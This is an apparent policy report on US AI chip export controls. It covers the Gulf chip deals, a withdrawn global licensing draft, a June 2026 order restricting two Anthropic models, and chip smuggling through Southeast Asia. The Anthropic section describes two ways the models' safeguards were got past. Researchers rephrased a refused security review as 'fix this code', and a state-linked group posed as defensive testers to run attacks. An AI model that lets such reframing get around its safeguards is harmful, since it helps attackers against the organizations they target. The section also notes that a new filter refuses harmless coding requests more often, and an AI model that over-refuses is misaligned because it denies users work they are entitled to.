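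According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, 2026, claiming that the administration had in effect removed all limits on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the headquarters rule still applied because it was older than the framework and the non-enforcement policy covered only what the framework had added. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the rule also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

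Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS's reading more plausibly reflects what it had intended. BIS warned companies in May 2025 against letting American chips train Chinese models, so it is unlikely to have meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy those chips without a license. But in its announcement that month, BIS told officials not to enforce the framework and made no exception for the headquarters rule. An exporter could defend a literal reading of the announcement, though a cautious exporter would have asked BIS before shipping.

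General Prohibition 10, another part of the EAR, forbids people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, which could have forced data centers to switch off any chips that had arrived without a required license. BIS told "bona fide" operators that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. That avoided a sudden shutdown for customers in Southeast Asia, but it also let Chinese subsidiaries that had obtained chips during the confusion keep running them. Neither BIS nor the press reports gave the number of chips involved.

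## Deals with Gulf states and the draft rule of March 2026

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework, President Trump announced a large AI agreement in Abu Dhabi. The United States would bargain with each country separately, offering chips in return for investment, security promises and distance from China, instead of publishing terms for every country. Winter-Levy had called this strategy leverage. The strategy led to agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and in early 2026 officials tried to turn it into a worldwide rule.

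### What each side promised

The main project in the Emirati agreement is a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt site, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). G42 builds the campus and American companies help run it. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Emirati ambassador in Washington promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

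A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), G42 would get 100,000 of these, and American companies with data centers in the country would get 400,000. The GB300, the main chip in the Gulf deals, has a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. Measured by TPP, a year's supply would be about 38 times the framework's default three-year allocation for a country.

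The split partly serves aim 2 (keeping the largest clusters under trusted jurisdiction) because the US government can regulate the American companies that would own most of the chips. But the buildings would still be within reach of the Emirati government. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the Emirates.

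Saudi Arabia's buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 it arranged to buy 18,000 GB300 chips, with hundreds of thousands more to follow over five years. By November it planned to buy 600,000, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in investment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) listed over $200 billion in new commercial deals with the Emirates, on top of the $1.4 trillion that the country had already pledged. The $1.4 trillion pledge came before the chip agreement, so it is hard to count as payment for the chips. The Emirates also agreed to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over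 China*. This narrower promise would be easier to check.

### How the security terms changed

The most detailed known security deal with the Emirates dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Chavez describes a binding agreement between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. G42 would screen out Chinese customers. A joint committee would review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers.

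In October 2025 Chavez found no comparable agreement for the Abu Dhabi campus or for Humain, but expected export licenses to ban Chinese technology and staff, require activity logs and give American officials the right to inspect.

The Gulf companies G42 and Humain received their first large licenses on November 19, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the statement did not detail.

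Less than eight months later, BIS dropped the license requirement for AI chip imports by G42, its affiliate Core42 and Emirati government agencies in a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register. The rule does the same for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS cited the Emirates' help in the war against Iran as one reason.

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) warned that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, and that limits on Chinese companies' remote access had disappeared along with the licenses. BIS's November 2026 rule has probably narrowed that gap, because it covers large-scale remote access by Chinese companies.

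BIS kept some leverage over G42. The company has reportedly promised to become an American company with mostly American owners. If it hasn't done so by April 6, 2027, it will have to apply to keep its license-free status. American ownership would give US officials more oversight of G42, but it would not stop the Emirati government from seizing the chips.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Qatar got its own agreement on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an allocation of up to 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for American companies' data centers there. The department linked the deal to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, over five times Qatar's annual economic output.

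| Country | Planned | Approved | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 chips a year | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no license for approved buyers since July 2026 | A first batch at G42 before July; first 200 megawatts of the campus built |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 for Humain | 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | Humain due to start installing about 27,000 in the last quarter of 2026 |
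| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Commerce agreed in November 2026 to authorize them | Too early for large deliveries |

The UAE met its construction target for 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December that the campus's first two buildings were complete, though they may not yet be full of working chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain has been slower. Its current plan with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

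A rough calculation suggests that construction now limits the Emirates more than export rules do:

1. Humain plans about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts, or roughly 320 per megawatt.
2. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 chips.
3. A full year's allowance of 500,000 chips would need about 1,560 megawatts, nearly eight times what the campus added in its first 19 months.

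The Emirates has other data centers, so this understates what it can use. The war has also slowed construction, and Leber and colleagues expected companies to hold back as long as the fighting lasted. The headline figure of 500,000 chips a year is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power the country will soon have.

### The draft of March 2026

On March 5, 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department was considering a worldwide licensing rule modeled on the Gulf deals. The department confirmed that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach." The draft rule would sort buyers mainly by how many chips they wanted, although countries such as Russia would still get none.

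| Size of order or installation, in GB300s | Equivalent in H100s | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Below 3,800 | Simple review, with an exemption from licensing if the buyer and seller met certain conditions |
| Up to 100,000 | Up to 380,000 | License, with assurances between governments |
| Up to 200,000 | Up to 760,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| Above that | Above 760,000 | A deal with the host government, including security guarantees, investment in American AI, or both |

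The small-order exemption required the seller to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Buyers had undermined the computer tiers of the 1990s by linking small machines, and the software requirement would have made that harder. But a buyer with physical control of the servers might find a way to disable the software.

News reports disagreed about when governments would get involved. In Reuters' account, the buyer's government would have to give assurances for orders of up to 100,000 chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a middle step in which the company would seek approval before applying for a license. In that version, the host government would be involved only in projects above 200,000 chips, and would have to provide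 both security assurances and matching investment. Reuters described assurances and investment as alternatives.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China. But Khan thought the license requirements were too broad, and worried that the administration wanted to use them as leverage over allies. The draft also did not cover model weights, which the framework had tried to protect.

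The administration withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas." That description is hard to accept because BIS had submitted the text for White House review as a final rule.

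### A French order for 40,000 chips

Suppose a French company ordered 40,000 GB300s for a data center near Lyon, and a Polish company placed the same order. Each order would have a total TPP of 2.4 billion, equivalent to about 152,000 H100s.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Framework | Draft of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French company | No license and no limit; the buyer signs a certificate, which the seller sends to BIS | License, with assurances from the French government or prior approval of the company |
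| Polish company | Three times Poland's default allocation, so the company needs national validated end user status | License, on the same terms as the French company |

Under the framework, the French company could have ordered as soon as it signed the certificate. The Polish company would have had to pass a security review, and even then its limit would not have covered the whole order until the second quarter of 2026.

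The draft would have resolved Poland's grievance by treating the two companies alike, but it would have given France a new one. In Reuters' account, French diplomats would have had to negotiate with Washington over an ordinary commercial purchase. The French company would not have had to invest in the United States initially, but it might have had to if it later expanded past 200,000 chips.

The effect of the thresholds would also have depended on whether BIS counted chips by order, company or site. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. If BIS had counted by company, Nscale would have been at the threshold for the top step. If it had counted by site, Nscale could have stayed well below that threshold by spreading the chips across several data centers.

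### Rewards for alignment

Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes exports of American technology rather than limiting them. The department invited groups of companies, led by American industry, to propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. A "pre-set" group must be able to supply every part of the package and keep it available. An "on-demand" group forms for one opportunity and supplies only what it requires. The Commerce Secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments.

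A ministry in a middle-group country could then buy a complete system from one government-backed group of companies instead of assembling it from several suppliers. That serves aim 4, keeping foreign buyers on American technology. The program doesn't exempt the companies from export controls, so they still need a license where one is required. The call for proposals ran for 90 days from April 1, 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of sales that the program made possible.

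Pax Silica rewards governments instead. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to build supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and AI among friendly countries. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), the other founding signatories were the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and the number of signatories had reached 25 by August 2026. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* also lists India, Germany, the Netherlands, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as members, along with newcomers such as Argentina and Kazakhstan.

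In June 2026 the United States added a separate statement on AI policy, which 35 countries had signed by August. Its signatories favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signing it requires political agreement but not better protection of chips, so the statement serves only half of aim 3.

Membership has had no consistent effect on access to chips. The Emirates and Qatar are members and have received generous terms, but both also offered large investments. Startmag does not name Saudi Arabia among the members, yet the Saudi company Humain got its licenses. Singapore was a founding member, but BIS singled it out along with four other countries in November 2026.

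### Bargaining compared with published tiers

Bargaining works best when the buyer has no other supplier. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that only the United States could supply the Gulf with advanced chips at scale, so it could demand concessions and steer Gulf money toward American priorities. Just Security likewise doubted that China could soon export chips in comparable numbers, and Huawei's limited production in 2026 supports that doubt. Bargaining also lets the United States ask each country for what it has to offer. The Emirates had capital, energy and military cooperation, none of which counts toward a tier based on export controls.

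The United States obtained disappointingly little for its own security. By 2024, before the large chip deals, G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment and agreed to screen out Chinese customers. When BIS relaxed the rules in July 2026, Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. They also pointed out that key figures close to Trump had benefited from Emirati connections. Bargaining makes such conflicts of interest harder to detect, because outsiders can't check a deal against published criteria.

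Supporters can reply that the July decision rewarded a wartime partner and that an American-owned G42 would be easier to supervise. Both are real benefits, but the administration could have asked for G42's change of ownership before lifting the license requirement.

Tying licenses to both investment and security creates another problem, because the two goals can conflict. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that future licenses would depend on how the Emirates' investments unfolded. If the Emirates guarded its chips well but invested too slowly, U.S. officials would have to refuse a safe buyer or drop their threat to withhold licenses. Officials would also be tempted to overlook a security breach, such as Chinese engineers being let into the data centers, if the Emirates was investing on schedule and they wanted to protect projects in the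 United States. The AI Diffusion Framework avoided this problem by giving middle-group countries no credit for investing in the United States.

Unequal treatment also encourages other countries to ask for more. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the Emirates' new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Leber and colleagues expected both to seek similar terms. Countries without a sovereign wealth fund have less to offer in return. Belmora, the hypothetical middle-group country, might protect its chips better than any Gulf state and still have nothing American negotiators want.

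Bargaining also makes it hard for buyers to plan. G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for approval to buy 35,000 chips, about a third of its expected allowance for one year. Deals can depend on individuals. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Winter-Levy told Hancock that Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. Huang soon returned to the job, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

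Chavez wanted to bring the separate deals into a common international framework with formal oversight. One way would be for the United States to publish minimum security conditions that countries could not avoid by investing more, and to bargain only over the number of chips and other benefits. A careful country without much money could then qualify for a reasonable supply, and the United States could still ask for more from countries that wanted huge campuses.

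Published tiers are predictable only if the government keeps to them, and the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Framework four months after publishing it. But publication makes a concession harder to withdraw quietly. The regulations now list the Emirates in group A:5, so a future administration would have to amend them publicly to remove the country.

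## The licensing order on two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreigner access to two of its AI models. The department published no rule or list of countries, and at first it made no exemptions, even for close allies or Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first time a government had used export controls to decide who could use an AI model, and it shows how hard it is to sort AI users by country the way officials sort chip buyers.

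### From shutdown to release

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing software flaws.

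News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle and, read literally, an American using Fable 5 from Paris.

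Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 reached foreign partners more slowly because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on who should get it.

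### A license requirement by letter

BIS issued the order through an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products for China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't require their formal approval.

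The letter relied on two legal provisions in a way that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls "without precedent." One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a license if an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision matches the government's stated fear, but the order was broader, applying to Canadians and Japanese as much as to Russians.

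### Sending a model and answering a question

Once a developer sends a model's weights abroad, it loses control of how the recipient uses them. When a foreign customer sends a question over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's computers and only the answer crosses the border. The developer can refuse the question, keep a record of it or close the customer's account.

The AI Diffusion Framework controlled weights, though BIS abandoned it in May 2025 without ever enforcing it. The June order controlled use.

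| | Framework's control on weights | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with some exceptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Exempt from the start | Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries | No foreign person or country |
| Foreign customer asking questions | No license | License |
| Notice | About four months | None |

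Suppose a French bank and an Indian bank both wanted an American model to check their software. Under the framework, both could have sent their code to a model in the United States, but only the French bank could have received a copy of the weights without a license. Under the June order, neither could have used Fable 5, even remotely.

Answering a user's question probably does not count as an export. Under the EAR, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees Fable's weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also did not treat the remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

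One of the government's two plausible replies was that a rival gets some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. The essay responds with an analogy to a program's machine-readable code. The EAR doesn't treat showing that code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

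*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the other reply, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. That is a good argument for controlling working attack code but a poor one for blocking a Canadian lawyer's contract summary, unless the model's safeguards are so weak that officials can't rely on it to refuse dangerous requests. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded its authority.

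### Sorting people instead of shipments

An inspector can visit the address where a chip seller delivers its chips. An AI company has a user's account, payment method and internet address, but none of these proves citizenship, and the user can disguise the internet address. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality data, so it might be able to separate users by nationality if the government issued a similar order. But it would have many people to check, since it says the recalled model had reached hundreds of millions.

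Nationality checks would also miss a spy using someone else's account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about 30 organizations. The group worked through ordinary commercial accounts and told the model that the work was defensive testing.

The June 26 list was more practical because it approved organizations, so a power company on the list could give access to staff of any nationality. Validated end users can similarly receive chips without a license for each shipment. G7 leaders discussed a similar "trusted partners" scheme that month. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the partners could be countries or companies. Such a scheme could work for a few hundred banks, utilities and security agencies, but would be far harder to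 run for a product sold to the public.

However, access to a model is easier to withdraw than chips. Once 10,000 chips are in Abu Dhabi, the US government needs someone's cooperation to stop them running, whereas Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours.

### Security or politics

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

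Anthropic described the bypass as minor. CEPA, a think tank that criticized the order, reports that the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems. When the model refused, they asked it to "fix this code," and it did. Anthropic says it later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them found the same flaws and reproduced the one demonstration of an attack.

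If Anthropic is right that China already had a model that could do the same thing, the order did little for aim 1, keeping computing power and what it makes possible from restricted states. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center found both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of such risks, but gave no details of this one.

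Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. This is a more serious possible reason for the order, and it would justify much stricter checks on who used Mythos. But the report relies on a single source and doesn't explain why the government also blocked Fable 5 for every ally.

Critics suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

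Officials were worried about more than one company, which complicates that suspicion. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Still, Anthropic got an order that threatened criminal penalties rather than a request. The security concern was probably genuine, but hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials quicker to use their harshest measure. Published criteria or a review by several departments would have made the motive easier to judge.

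Anthropic made security concessions in response to the licensing order. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. An executive order of June 2 had made pre-release review voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part.

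### The reaction among allies

The G7 summit in France began three days after the shutdown. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist," according to Newsday (2026), and warned that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could switch off access. This is where the order conflicts with aim 4, keeping foreign buyers on American technology. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compared the likely damage to that from Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After the leaks, European customers looked for local suppliers, and the distrust outlasted the Obama administration's reforms.

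France responded fastest. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French developer Mistral, and said that recent days had shown the danger of relying on partners' goodwill, according to Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*

Other reactions were less dramatic. The EU and several European governments were angry about depending on American technology but still wanted more of it. On July 1 the European Commission said it wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos, and that it was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, the week before.

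### Whether such orders push countries toward their own models

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that a government can't treat foreign AI as reliable once it has seen another government switch it off. They expect countries to build their own models or use open ones. Their best precedent is satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe, despite being an ally, built its own system, Galileo.

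Galileo shows that allies will pay for independence, but independence in AI is harder to keep. A navigation satellite does the same job for years, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a leading training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building the most advanced models independently.

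The evidence that the June order itself changed countries' plans is thin. Britain had launched a £500 million program for domestic AI companies in April, and the EU had announced its own plans shortly before the order. Kerry wrote on July 1 that 46 countries were funding about 135 national AI projects, but the order was then less than three weeks old and could hardly have prompted many of them. Lecornu's announcement is better evidence because it cited the cutoff. However, Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that businesses may be reluctant to rely on local AI if it costs more or works less well. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalizing from a single case.

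The case for open models as a backup is stronger. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models after turning off those models' safeguards.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
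| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

Kimi K3 is therefore a poor substitute for Mythos in the hardest security work, but many defensive jobs, such as sorting alerts and reviewing routine code, don't need the best model. It is also affordable to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million before electricity and staff. A cluster of that size might serve a security agency but not a whole economy.

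Relying on open models creates a different dependence, because the best ones are Chinese. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that China may restrict exports of its most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open models. Neither government could easily recall weights that a country had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights and buy enough hardware to run them before a cutoff, as Samsung stockpiled photoresist when Japan tightened its licensing.

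## Chip diversion and rented computing power in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have obtained computing power through Southeast Asia in two ways. Smugglers have moved chips from the region into China, which breaks American law. Data centers in the region have also rented out access to their chips to Chinese customers over the internet, which was generally legal until November 2026.

### How the two routes work

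A typical diversion goes as follows.

1. A buyer in China asks a broker for servers that American rules keep out of the country.
2. The broker finds or sets up a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no visible Chinese owner.
3. The company orders the servers and falsely states that it will use them in its own data center.
4. The supplier ships them without a license, because nothing in the paperwork calls for one.
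5. The company sells the servers on, often through more brokers, until they arrive in Hong Kong or mainland China.

In a rental, the Malaysian company installs the servers in Malaysia, and the chips stay there. The Chinese customer sends its data and programs over the network and gets the results back.

| Period | Shipping restricted chips to China | Selling them to a company in Malaysia or Singapore | Renting them there to a Chinese company |
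|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | License, normally refused | No license | Generally legal |
| October 2023 to November 2026 | License, normally refused; case-by-case review for the H200 from January 2026 | No license, unless the buyer's ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country | Generally legal, except for blacklisted customers and forbidden uses such as weapons |
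| Since November 19, 2026 | Unchanged | License for most buyers | License above a set amount, with 90 days for existing facilities to get one |

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, confirms that Southeast Asian data centers could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the United States acted. However, the 2023 rules also aimed to curb shipments of chips that someone else acquired for a Chinese company, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters investigation. A data center could buy chips for its own business and then rent them to Alibaba, but it might have needed a license to buy them on Alibaba's behalf.

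### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China. That range now looks far too low, since CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents and compares this with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. All three estimates exclude rented chips.

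| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch averaged two calculations. One started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

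The other calculation started from the black market in China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors can advertise. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the 204 to 12,000 chips each might sell in a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got a median of about 700,000 chips.

The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. For its central estimate, Epoch assumes that journalists and officials detect a quarter of it, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. At that rate, the median of 530,000 smuggled chips implies that about 130,000 of the chips that arrived were detected. The total would fall to about 165,000 if the detection rate were 80 percent and rise to 1.3 million if it were 10 percent.

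The estimates also agree partly because they share inputs. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about vendors. Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 107,000 H100s. Such gaps can have innocent causes, since two countries may classify the same goods differently or disagree about the origin of a shipment that passed through Hong Kong.

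Documented shipments add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 450 chips at the same price. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, hidden inside larger contracts, between July 2025 and January 2026. A total in the hundreds of thousands of chips is plausible, but nobody has documented most of it shipment by shipment.

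### The main prosecutions

According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. The table lists the main American and Singaporean cases, with figures mostly from Epoch.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
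| Supermicro employees, United States | $2.5 billion of servers, or about 80,000 chips | Indicted |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions, United States | About 1,600 H100s | Charged |
| Janford Realtor, United States | 400 A100s | Charged |
| Li Ming and Aperia, Singapore | $390 million of servers, or about 15,600 H100s | Charged |
| Another executive, Singapore | 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips | Charged in November 2026 |

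Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that had no room to store or use most of them, and that brokers then took the servers to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

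The Supermicro case and the suspicions about the Singaporean company Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations. Neither has been proved in court. If both were badly overstated, Epoch's first estimate would be much lower, but the one based on Chinese vendors would not.

Singapore enforces its own laws rather than American export rules, so it prosecutes false statements made to suppliers. According to Garekar, its Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Supermicro.

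### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers across Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. In December 2026, Reuters published details of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a combined $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

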